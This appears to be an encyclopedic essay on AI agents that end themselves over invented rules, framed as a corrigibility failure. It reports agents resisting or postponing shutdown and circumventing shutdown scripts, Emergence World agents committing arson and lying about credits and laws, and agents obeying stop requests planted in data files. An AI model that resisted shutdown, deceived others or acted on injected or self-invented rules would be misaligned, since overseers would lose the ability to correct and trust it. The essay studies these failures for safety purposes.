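# AI agents that end themselves over invented rules, as a failure of corrigibility

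## Background: shutdown, corrigibility and agents with memory

Unfounded self-termination happens when an AI agent ends itself although nobody with the authority to shut it down has told it to, and no real rule calls for it. The agent may be following a rule that it made up, wrote in its own notes and later treated as binding. The best-known possible case is Mira, an agent that voted for its own removal in the 2026 simulation Emergence World, though accounts differ on whether anyone had enacted the rule behind that vote.

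People who work on AI safety have mostly worried about agents that refuse to stop, rather than agents that shut themselves down. They want AI systems to have corrigibility, which is a disposition to let the people responsible for a system correct, change or shut it down, without resisting or steering their decision. An agent that shuts itself down may look corrigible without being so. Whether it is corrigible depends on why it stopped, and that depends on where it got its reasons.

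### Agents and their memory

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to use a tool (open a file, send a message, cast a vote), the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Tools let the model's outputs affect the world. If one of them can end the agent's own process or file a request for its removal, the agent can initiate its own shutdown with a tool request, just as it would open a file.

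At each step, the model relies only on its trained parameters and the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. Models also recall material less accurately as the window fills up, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. A job that lasts for days will exceed any window. *Memory as Asset* (2026) recounts that early agents' behaviour depended only on the current prompt and the limited window, so nothing they learned in one task carried over to the next.

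Persistent memory is the usual remedy. It is text that the software stores outside the model and feeds back to it in later turns or sessions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the arrangement with two equations, which in slightly simplified notation read:

action(t) = π( input(t), Read(memory(t), input(t)), goals(t) )

memory(t+1) = Update( memory(t), input(t), action(t), feedback(t), reward(t) )

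Here π is the model's way of choosing actions. In the first equation, each action depends partly on what the agent retrieves from memory, and in the second, the next state of memory depends partly on the action. So the agent's past outputs shape its future ones through a memory it helps to fill.

To illustrate the cycle, suppose that a user corrects an assistant's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The assistant writes a note each time and later summarises the notes into one general statement, that the user prefers the day before the month. Du uses these corrections to show how records of single events turn into general knowledge. Some weeks later, the assistant retrieves the statement at the start of a new task and formats a report accordingly. The statement is probably right, but once it has replaced the notes, a reader of the memory can no longer tell that the assistant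 inferred it and the user never said it.

Agents also summarise to save space. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has the model summarise the history, then starts a fresh window with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Details go missing this way. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round of compression but be gone by the third.

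Stored text reaches an agent's context in more than one way. *Memorix* (2026) describes rule files, such as the AGENTS.md file in a software project, which the software loads in full before the loop starts. Ordinary files enter the context only if the agent opens them. Agents also save intermediate results and copies of files they have read, and often reread them in later sessions. An operator's instruction and an agent's old guess can therefore appear together in the context as much the same kind of text.

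Safety depends on what the agent does with that text. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents whose state persists, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that persistence changes what stored information can do. A saved credential can open a system long after the user meant it to lapse. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. Checking the current prompt and tool calls is enough for an agent that forgets everything between tasks, but an agent that remembers may already have the fault in its stored memory.

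### Why the usual fear is resistance

The worry that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than language-model agents. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) asks the audience to imagine a robot built to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any course of action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own standard. A sufficiently capable robot would therefore try to prevent being turned off, even if nobody had given it a fear of death.

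Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Self-preservation is one of these intermediate goals. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

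In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this proves less than is often assumed. An agent may have several goals, and respect for human preferences could be among them. Even if survival serves one goal, it does not follow that it serves all the agent's goals taken together, or that the agent will probably fight to survive. In some experiments, leading models got around a shutdown script and continued their task, but Thorstad thinks these experiments are too limited to support predictions of catastrophe.

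Thorstad's objection targets arguments for existential risk, but it also resolves an apparent puzzle about agents that end themselves. Self-termination would be almost inexplicable if every capable agent had a built-in drive to preserve itself. But the argument for self-preservation gives agents only a reason to survive, which other reasons can outweigh. An agent that gives great weight to following rules, and believes a rule requires it to end itself, has a strong reason to do so even if the rule doesn't exist.

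### The corrigibility conditions, including the neglected one

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of how an agent should behave instead. It describes a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

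To make the problem precise they narrowed it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. They asked for a function that meets five conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
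3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. Any agents it builds obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it gets on with its normal work.

Most discussion concerns the first two. The third may seem unnecessary at first, because if the aim is an agent that people can turn off, it isn't obvious why an agent that turns itself off would be a problem.

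If the reward for shutting down is too high, the agent has a reason to make its programmers press the button. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent, that shutting down after a press is worth 100, and that the programmers will press with a probability of 0.1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100, which is 19. If the agent does something alarming that reduces the value of its normal work to 9 but raises the probability of a press to 0.9, the expected value becomes 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.9, so the agent will do it. Soares and colleagues prove that for any such action there is a level of reward for shutdown above which the agent prefers to take the action. They point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it. If the reward is too low, the agent will instead give up some of its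 normal work to prevent the press.

Making the agent indifferent to shutdown also fails. This approach compensates the agent so that being shut down is worth exactly what it expects to get if nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The unpressed case is then worth 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, causing its own shutdown on tails to avoid getting nothing.

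Later work has mostly kept the condition. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. On this account, trying to cause a press challenges human control of the button, just as trying to prevent one does. Nayebi's 2026 workshop paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the condition as "No self-shutdown incentives" and builds it into a scoring scheme. The highest-priority component gives the agent +1 for waiting for a human decision and −1 for either acting or switching itself off without one.

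Thorstad disagrees and drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. That exception seems fair, but it is narrow. It concerns an agent that is in fact dangerous, and people still decide whether to make the request.

None of these models quite describes an agent that acts on a made-up rule. In the formal work, the agent causes its own shutdown because it prefers the result. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent's observation determines whether someone has pressed the button, so the agent cannot be wrong about it. Without that assumption, a new kind of failure is possible, in which an agent that has no wish to be shut down and intends to obey real commands stops because it wrongly believes it received one.

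### Confabulation

In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with answers that seem plausible given what else one knows, and believing them. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient called Henry, who has memory impairments from damage to the frontal part of the brain. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false.

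Clinicians call this confabulation. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* gives the usual definition, which is the generation of false memories without intention to deceive. Patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, and some act on their false memories. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* defines confabulation broadly enough to include the actions themselves.

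Confabulation is easy to distinguish from lying, because a liar believes the statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. It is harder to distinguish from ordinary factual error, because both are sincere and usually false. They differ in how the statement came about. Someone who misreads a calendar and turns up on the wrong day had a source and got it wrong, whereas Henry has no reliable memory of his wedding and produces an answer anyway. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can even be true. The standard definition requires it to be false, and falsehood is what matters when an agent acts on a rule. Still, the argument is a useful warning that checking whether a memory is plausible, or even correct, is different from checking where it came from.

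The word can be applied to a language model if the model produces a false statement, shows no sign of a plan to mislead anyone, and treats the statement as true in its later steps. This use need not imply that the model has a mind like Henry's.

### What makes a rule real

A norm, such as a rule, law or order, is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do. An agent can't check a norm the way it checks an ordinary factual claim. If it reads in its notes that a server is down, it can test the server, but it has no comparable test for a note that agents must shut down after three failed tasks. That rule is real only if someone entitled to make it did make it.

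A shutdown command is valid only if it comes from a principal (a person or body whose instructions the agent is meant to follow) who has the authority to order a shutdown and has actually done so. The agent therefore has no valid command if the order came from a stranger with no right to give it, or if a project manager had that right but never used it. In some simulated societies, the agents can pass laws by vote, so they are among the rule-makers. The question is then whether the vote took place and passed.

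Ding and colleagues draw a similar distinction for everything an agent stores, between a record's authority (who or what permits it to influence an action) and its provenance (the source, time and chain of changes that produced it). They add that authority has to be current, so a withdrawn permission no longer licenses anything. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of their six categories, while 160 dealt with how records change or expire. They found that most of the literature treats every stored item as equally allowed to influence an action.

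A confabulated norm is a rule, law or order that an agent treats as binding although no one with authority made it. If a memory system doesn't record where rules came from or what authority they have, a confabulated norm can be stored alongside real rules with nothing to distinguish it from them.

Imagine two agents on the same kind of job. The operator sends the first one a shutdown command, and it saves its work, writes a short closing message and ends its process. The second receives no command, but it finds a rule in its notes that agents must terminate if they exceed their budget. It wrote that rule itself some weeks earlier, based on a guess. It has exceeded its budget, so it shuts down in the same way. Anyone who checks only whether an agent stops tidily will rate the two the same, although the first accepted shutdown and the second ended itself over a rule it had invented.

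## The Emergence World agent that voted for its own removal

Mira was an agent in a simulated town whose residents could vote to remove one another, and it cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Judging whether it acted on a rule that didn't exist requires knowing how the town made its rules.

### Five towns that differed only in the model

The New York company Emergence AI built the simulation to study how agents behave over weeks, since most tests of agents last minutes or hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the same virtual town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. They shared a map, tools, rules and cast of characters, and differed only in the language models running the agents. Each town therefore had its own Mira, whose job was to analyse the other agents' behaviour. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok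 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). In the mixed town, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

The agents did everything through a set of more than 120 tools, which let them walk around, talk, write blog posts and do research, but also punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by pitching their achievements to the others. Each agent had a timestamped memory of events, a diary, a record of its relationships and a small "soul" store for its core beliefs.

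Each town started with a constitution of five articles, covering amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the currency. None provides for removing an agent. Under Article 1, agents change the constitution by submitting proposals at the Town Hall, and a proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it. The proposer automatically counts as a vote in favour, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more. It fails as soon as it can no longer reach 70%, which takes four votes against in a town that size.

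The Town Hall Administrator, a separate language-model agent that the residents cannot see, carries out proposals that pass. Akkil and colleagues write that it acts only in response to proposals. It reviews new ones for clarity and duplication and tracks their status. After a successful vote, it can amend the constitution, register a new tool, or create or remove an agent. The platform therefore allowed removal by vote from the start, even though the constitution didn't mention it. Desmarais likewise reports in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote at a council meeting.

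The five towns ended up very different. The crime counts in the table below cover successful assaults, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*. The other figures are from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
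| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected their energy and died within a week without casting a vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour.

Akkil and colleagues labelled the all-Gemini town "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", meaning that its agents talked a great deal and kept up elaborate shared stories with no basis in the recorded state of the world, while the number of crimes kept rising. Agents in the Gemini and mixed towns made claims such as "I rewrote the ledger", although no tool let them alter the credit records.

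The researchers assigned the label "shared hallucination" by hand, using a rubric that they call coarse and didn't apply strictly. For example, they define "dysfunction without governance" as having an intact population, but they gave that label to the GPT-5-mini town, where everyone died. "Shared hallucination" also describes a whole town, so it gives some reason to suspect that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash treat ungrounded stories as fact, but it can't show that a particular agent made up a particular law.

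### The fires, the vote and the diary

Emergence AI described the removal in two sentences of its blog post. The company wrote that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after a breakdown in governance and relationships. Mira's diary described the act as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company mentioned neither an invented rule nor a removal law. Akkil and colleagues don't describe the vote, although they recount other episodes from the same study in detail.

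According to Modernity.news' *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh*t* (2026), Mira and another Gemini agent, Flora, assigned each other as romantic partners, then set fire to the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower as the town's government broke down. Mira later ended the relationship, voted for its own deletion and sent Flora a last message: "See you in the permanent archive."

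The paper's data fit the part about arson. Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of 237 explicit violations in the mixed town to Flora and Mira, including 25 fires set by Mira. The exact numbers may be unreliable. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 28 fires for Flora, but its description of Flora's arson campaign gives 56, and the blog post reports 352 crimes in the town, compared with the breakdown's 237 violations. But on any of these counts, the other residents had good reason to want both agents gone.

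Reports differ on where this happened. The security company Malwarebytes listed self-deletion among the 683 incidents in the all-Gemini town, but all ten of that town's original agents were still alive at the end of the run that Akkil and colleagues published. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, and ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) both place the story in the mixed town, where seven agents died. Mira and Flora ran on Gemini there too, which probably explains the mix-up. If the removal happened in the published run, it happened in the mixed town, but the company behind the experiment ran each configuration several times and didn't specify in its two sentences which run it was describing.

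### Two stories about the rule

The idea that Mira acted on an invented rule comes from news coverage. Channel 4 News posted that one agent "ended up voting to delete itself, based on a rule it had…", and the copy of the post in the Modernity.news article breaks off there. The missing words matter because imagining a rule is quite different from drafting or passing one. Modernity.news chose the strongest reading and wrote that the agent voted for its deletion after "hallucinating an entirely new rule".

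The Guardian gave a different account, in which the other residents wrote the rule in response to real misconduct. In a passage that ThePrint quotes, the newspaper said the self-deletion was possible only because "other agents were so concerned about their behaviour they autonomously drafted" an "agent removal act". ThePrint adds that 70% of the agents voted to eliminate Mira, and that Mira voted for its own deletion.

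Modernity.news printed both accounts. Its article opens with the hallucinated rule, but some paragraphs later it reports that Mira voted for its own deletion "under a drafted 'Agent Removal Act'". Both could be true if Mira invented the act and other agents then took it up, but nobody reported that. The word "drafted" doesn't show that the act had passed, because agents draft many proposals that never do.

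ThePrint was repeating the Guardian, and Modernity.news was working from Channel 4's post, so counting the outlets on each side would be misleading. The story also changed as it spread. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "self-deletion" as a harmful behaviour alongside arson, theft and violence. That word suggests that an agent deleted itself on its own, but the platform required other agents' votes. Huxiu compared Mira's choice to Camus's question of whether life is worth living, a comparison that involves no law.

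Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as inventing a rule. In Emergence World, agents came up with every law beyond the five starting articles, including 15 in the mixed town alone. An agent that thinks of a law, proposes it and wins the vote has invented a rule only in the way any legislator does, which is different from confabulating a norm.

### What the platform would have allowed

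There are three possible explanations for Mira's vote. Mira may have acted on a removal law that nobody had adopted. An agent, perhaps Mira itself, may have invented the law, which the town then enacted. Or the law may have been real and Mira misapplied it, for instance by reading a law that let agents remove a member as one that required Mira to vote for its own removal.

The design makes it hard for an imaginary law to remove anyone. The Administrator removes an agent when a proposal passes, so there should have been an actual proposal to remove Mira, with enough real votes behind it. The company's word "decisive" suggests the same, because a vote can only be decisive if others have already brought the count close to the threshold. With ten agents voting, six others would have had to support the removal. With only four left, two others would have been enough. (The dead apparently didn't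 count, since the mixed town's few survivors went on passing proposals.)

So the town probably did decide to remove Mira, but Mira could still have voted yes because of an invented law. Suppose Mira had a note in its memory that arsonists must leave the town, though no such law existed, and a proposal to remove Mira was one vote short. Mira votes yes because of the note, the proposal passes, and the Administrator carries it out. Mira has then ended itself over a rule that nobody made, even though every step at the Town Hall was in order.

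The Guardian's explanation also has a weakness. The platform already let agents remove one another, so they didn't need to draft an act to make removal possible. A simple proposal to remove Mira would have been enough. The "agent removal act" may have been that proposal under a grand title, or a general law that came before it. If it was a general law, its legal effect is unclear, because the agents could already do what it allowed.

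The records that would decide between these readings should exist. Akkil and colleagues say that the platform logs every proposal, vote, tool call and memory write. The relevant patterns would look roughly like this:

| Reading | Proposals and votes | Mira's memory, diary and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopted the law | A proposal to remove Mira passed, but no general removal law did | Mira cites a law that is not in the constitution |
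| The town enacted it | A removal law reached 70% before the vote on Mira | Mira cites the law as the town passed it |
| Mira misapplied it | A removal law passed, but it didn't cover Mira's case or require its vote | Mira cites the law as an obligation |

The timing matters as much as the contents. If Mira wrote down the law two days before the town passed it, Mira was acting on an invented rule during those two days. Checking only the constitution at the end of the run would miss this, because the law would appear there.

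A proposal's status is also not enough by itself to show that the proposal was carried out. The mixed town's agents proposed creating a new resident, Lux v1.07, and the Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the roster of characters. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux, with a welcome protocol and an open letter. The Administrator is also a language model, and here the official record was wrong. Anyone checking Mira's removal would therefore want to compare the proposal's status with the votes and the roster.

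The company quoted only one phrase from Mira's diary about its reasons, in which Mira called its vote an "act of agency". The phrase doesn't mention a law, and an agent that thought a rule left it no choice would be unlikely to describe its vote that way. This is slight evidence against the idea that Mira was following a rule, real or imagined, though it rests on a single phrase that the company selected.

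Even in the Guardian's version, if Mira's vote was decisive, there was no order to remove it until it voted, so it wasn't simply obeying one. In the terms of Soares and colleagues, Mira helped to press the button, which their neglected third condition is meant to rule out. A valid removal law would make the result legitimate in the town, but Mira still wouldn't have been obeying an existing order.

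### False claims about rejected proposals

The evidence is better for other agents' statements about the law. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search 70,489 logged actions for deception, then compared what it flagged with the database. They also checked claims about the state of the world directly. In the mixed town, they found two false statements about proposals. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE", although the town had rejected it, and an agent declared that a proposal had passed when it had failed 37 hours earlier.

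These two statements are the closest thing in the study to a confabulated norm, because in each case an agent claimed the town had adopted a proposal that it had voted down. But an agent with a confabulated norm must treat the rule as binding. The study instead classified Flora's statement as deception, defined as deliberate falsehood, and the other as misinformation, defined as spreading claims known to be false. If these classifications are right, the agents knew what the law was and lied about it.

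The paper, however, tests whether the statements were false. Its criterion for confirming misinformation is that a claim conflicts with the database, which a sincere mistake would also do. For the 37-hour claim, it adds that the agent had itself voted on the proposal. The vote shows that the agent knew of the proposal, but the agent may never have looked up the result. For Flora's claim, the paper cites only the rejection.

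Their evidence of lying about credits is much better. The Mira in the Grok town (a different agent from the one that voted for its removal) held about 15 credits while telling others that it was dying and needed one credit. The software writes an agent's balance into its prompt at every turn, so the model had the true figure. The authors also note that the agent repeated the claim for long enough to rule out an outdated prompt.

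The prompt template that Akkil and colleagues published has places for the agent's memories, needs and balance, so an agent that misstates its balance contradicts its own prompt. The template has no place for the current status of proposals. To find out whether a proposal passed, an agent has to use a tool that reads the proposal or the constitution. Otherwise it can only go by its memory, which may contain nothing more recent than a hopeful note from before the vote closed. An agent that misstates a proposal's outcome may therefore be accurately repeating an old memory.

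A third false claim, about an agent called Lux v1.07, shows how easily this could happen. The paper counts the claim as the fabrication of an agent that didn't exist. Lux was not in the roster, but the Town Hall had marked its creation as implemented, so an agent that read this mark had a reasonable basis for believing Lux existed. If the statement came after the mark, calling it a fabrication seems unfair.

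Flora may still have lied. Gemini agents made 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town, which makes a lie somewhat more likely, although that count presumably includes the Article 15 announcement. If the logs show that Flora opened the proposal after its rejection and then announced that it was in force, an error would be hard to believe. A diary entry or a to-do item about misleading the others would be stronger evidence of a lie. Evidence that Flora obeyed the article when doing so was against its interests would point the other way, since a liar has little reason to comply with a law that it knows to be void. A mix-up over numbering should also be ruled out, because the town added 15 articles to its original five and may at some point have had a different Article 15 that was in force.

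On the published evidence, the 37-hour claim looks at least as likely to be a mistake as a lie, and Flora's could be either. In both cases, an agent publicly asserted a law that the town had already rejected. The software blocked tool calls whose preconditions weren't met, but it didn't check what agents told each other about the law.

### One removal in one run

Mira's removal is a single event, and nobody has published figures on how often anything like it occurred. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but report only one representative run for each town. They found that each town's overall character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, but they don't report whether a Mira voted for its own removal in any other run. The towns also received live news and weather, so nobody can replay the same 15 days with one thing changed to find out what caused Mira's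 vote.

The researchers used cheaper models rather than the strongest of the time because ten agents running for 15 days make many model calls, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently. Emergence AI called the case a "milestone for multi-agent research", but said in the same post that it was not making causal claims about the underlying models. That caution is warranted, because the case shows only that an agent can take part in ending itself when the platform gives it a way to do so. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash tends to do this, let alone that language models in general do.

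The logs could answer most of the questions that press coverage left open. Akkil and colleagues state that they are releasing anonymised logs of the representative runs, including the raw votes, proposals and tool calls. An undated README in Emergence AI's public *Emergence World* repository lists both the tool-call data and the research paper as "coming soon", so it appears to be older than the paper, and the data may have been released since. The README links to replays of all five towns. A replay of the mixed town might show who proposed the removal and when, but finding out why Mira voted for it would require the text in the model's context at that moment.

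In the same README, Emergence AI announced a second season with the newer models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, plus another mixed town. If a Mira in one of those towns faces a removal vote, it would be most useful to record whether it looks up the law before voting.

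## What separates accepting shutdown from acting on an invented rule

Whether an agent was right to stop depends on a fact outside the agent, namely whether someone with authority had told it to. Combining that fact with whether the agent stops gives four cases:

| | The agent stops | The agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A valid command exists | Acceptance | Resistance |
| No valid command exists | Unfounded self-termination | Normal operation |

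A rule made in advance counts as a command here if someone with authority really made it. An agent that ends its process after three hours because its operator set a three-hour limit has accepted shutdown, even though no one sent it a message then.

The table does not record why an agent stopped. Suppose an agent finds an invented budget rule in its notes and starts to shut itself down. Just then, its operator sends a shutdown command for unrelated reasons, and the agent never reads it. The table counts this as acceptance because a valid command existed and the agent stopped, but the timing was a coincidence. Accepting shutdown also requires the agent to stop because of the command.

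Older machines are open to the same two errors. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) gives the example of an escalator's emergency button. Bystanders may fail to press it while someone is trapped, or someone may press it for no reason and injure riders with the sudden halt. Perez argues that a stop mechanism needs both a working switch and settled answers about who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. An agent with an invented rule has a working switch and something it takes for evidence, but nobody with authority has settled those questions.

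### Agents tend to trade one error for the other

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured both errors in the same models. They took recordings of agents at work on programming tasks, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop and looked at what the model did next. In one set of runs the request arrived as plain text, with no way to check who had sent it. In another, they hid a request inside data that the agent was reading, such as a spreadsheet file or the result of a database query. Text in a data file has no authority over the agent, so there the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

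| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check where a request comes from face a tradeoff between obeying planted requests and ignoring genuine ones. The tradeoff isn't strict, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both counts. Qwen 3.8 27B never obeyed a planted request, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones, so it may tend to disregard messages about stopping.

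Only the experimenters' intent made the genuine requests in these runs genuine. A model that ignored one as a possible forgery may have been careful, and it would be harsh to call that "resistance". The planted requests also came from someone other than the model. An agent may trust its own notes more than a stranger's data file, so these figures don't show how often models would obey a rule they had invented themselves.

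### Three marks of real acceptance

The first sign that an agent accepts shutdown is that it stops because of a command, not because of a reason it came up with itself. Thorstad illustrates this with a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to, because its preference conditional on the order differs from its unconditional one. Likewise, an agent that accepts shutdown can prefer to finish its task and still stop on command, and without the command it carries on. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach the same conclusion mathematically, showing that an agent can't be both useful and easy to shut down if it treats the human's preference about shutdown as fixed. The preference has to depend on the instruction the human actually gives,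 and they say this dependence is hard to learn from examples of human choices.

An agent's consent to its own removal can also depend on how the choice is described. In one experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), eight models voted on a fixed law that permanently deactivated a named agent. The experiment varied the circumstances and a short note in the prompt, which in some cases described a duty to the community and in others the harm of removal. A single sentence could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. That isn't a fault in itself, because nobody had ordered these agents to leave and they were free to vote either way. But if one sentence from an experimenter can change an agent's willingness to end itself that much, a sentence in the agent's own notes presumably could too.

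The stated reason also affects whether models obey orders. In the runs without a source check, models failed to obey 31.1% of the Terminal-Bench requests that cited a nearly exhausted token budget (a limit on how much text the model may process). They failed to obey only 3.1% of those that cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, although both messages ordered the agent to terminate immediately. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since a human overseer has clearer authority than an automatic warning. But in one case Kimi K3 treated a budget message as a deadline rather than an order to stop, writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

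An agent sees only text about a command, so its behaviour can depend on the command only if it can tell real commands from false ones. In their main runs, Biyani and colleagues named a trusted operator and let the models check each request's cryptographic signature. Fable 5's rate of failing to obey genuine Terminal-Bench requests fell from 23.0% to zero, and Kimi K3's fell from 29.1% to 3.9%. The instructions for these runs also explained how to stop, so the signature check may not account for the whole drop. Checking also doesn't guarantee obedience. Kimi K3 verified one request but still postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix and not yet submitted it.

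Second, an agent that accepts shutdown is stopping only because of the command. If the operator cancels the command while the agent is still saving its work, the agent has no reason left to stop and goes back to its task. Nobody can cancel an invented rule, because nobody issued it, but a principal can tell the agent that the rule doesn't exist. An agent that had made an ordinary mistake would then drop the rule, but one that clung to it as firmly as some patients cling to false memories would go on shutting down.

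Perez describes a case in which Anthropic behaved much as an agent that accepts shutdown should, complying with an order while arguing that it was unjustified, and resuming service once the matter was settled. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing by 1 July, after training a filter against the security bypass that had prompted the order. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

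The third mark of accepting shutdown is that the agent leaves the decision to its principal. It may still report a fault, or even recommend its own shutdown, as long as it is honest. Nayebi's scoring scheme penalises an agent for switching itself off without waiting. It also rewards truthfulness, partly so that the agent has no incentive to talk a human into shutting it down for false reasons. The scheme counts a statement as truthful only if it is true, so a sincere mistake also loses points.

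An agent can pass on an invented rule in good faith. Suppose it tells its operator that company policy requires the agent's termination, and the operator trusts it and agrees. A human has then made the decision, but based on a policy that doesn't exist. To give the operator a real choice, the agent would also have to report where it got the rule.

### What Thornley's theorems show

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Thornley defines preventing and causing in terms of probabilities. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. Preventing means trying to lower that probability to some f, and causing means trying to raise it to some h. Thornley then proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions. Most of these conditions sound harmless,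 such as the condition that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

According to the first theorem, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

Suppose the probability of shutdown is 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the button press (f), 0.3 if it leaves the button alone (g) and 0.9 if it tries to cause the press (h). Suppose also that the agent values being shut down at 5 and continuing at 8. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1, trying to prevent the press is worth 7.7 and trying to cause it is worth 5.3, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the agent comes to believe that a rule forbids it to continue, and its value for continuing falls to 2, these options are worth 2.9, 2.3 and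 4.7 respectively, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

Thornley's probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, so a false belief is enough to turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. It assumes that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its working life can be short or long, it can discover between zero and five facts, and for a life of given length it always prefers more facts. If it has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts, it must prefer a short life with four facts to a long one with three, and a long life with four to a short one with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one,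 and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

The third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to avoid shutdown or to bring it about, whichever they prefer. For example, an agent patient enough to choose 101 facts at the next step over 50 facts now would also give up those 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101.

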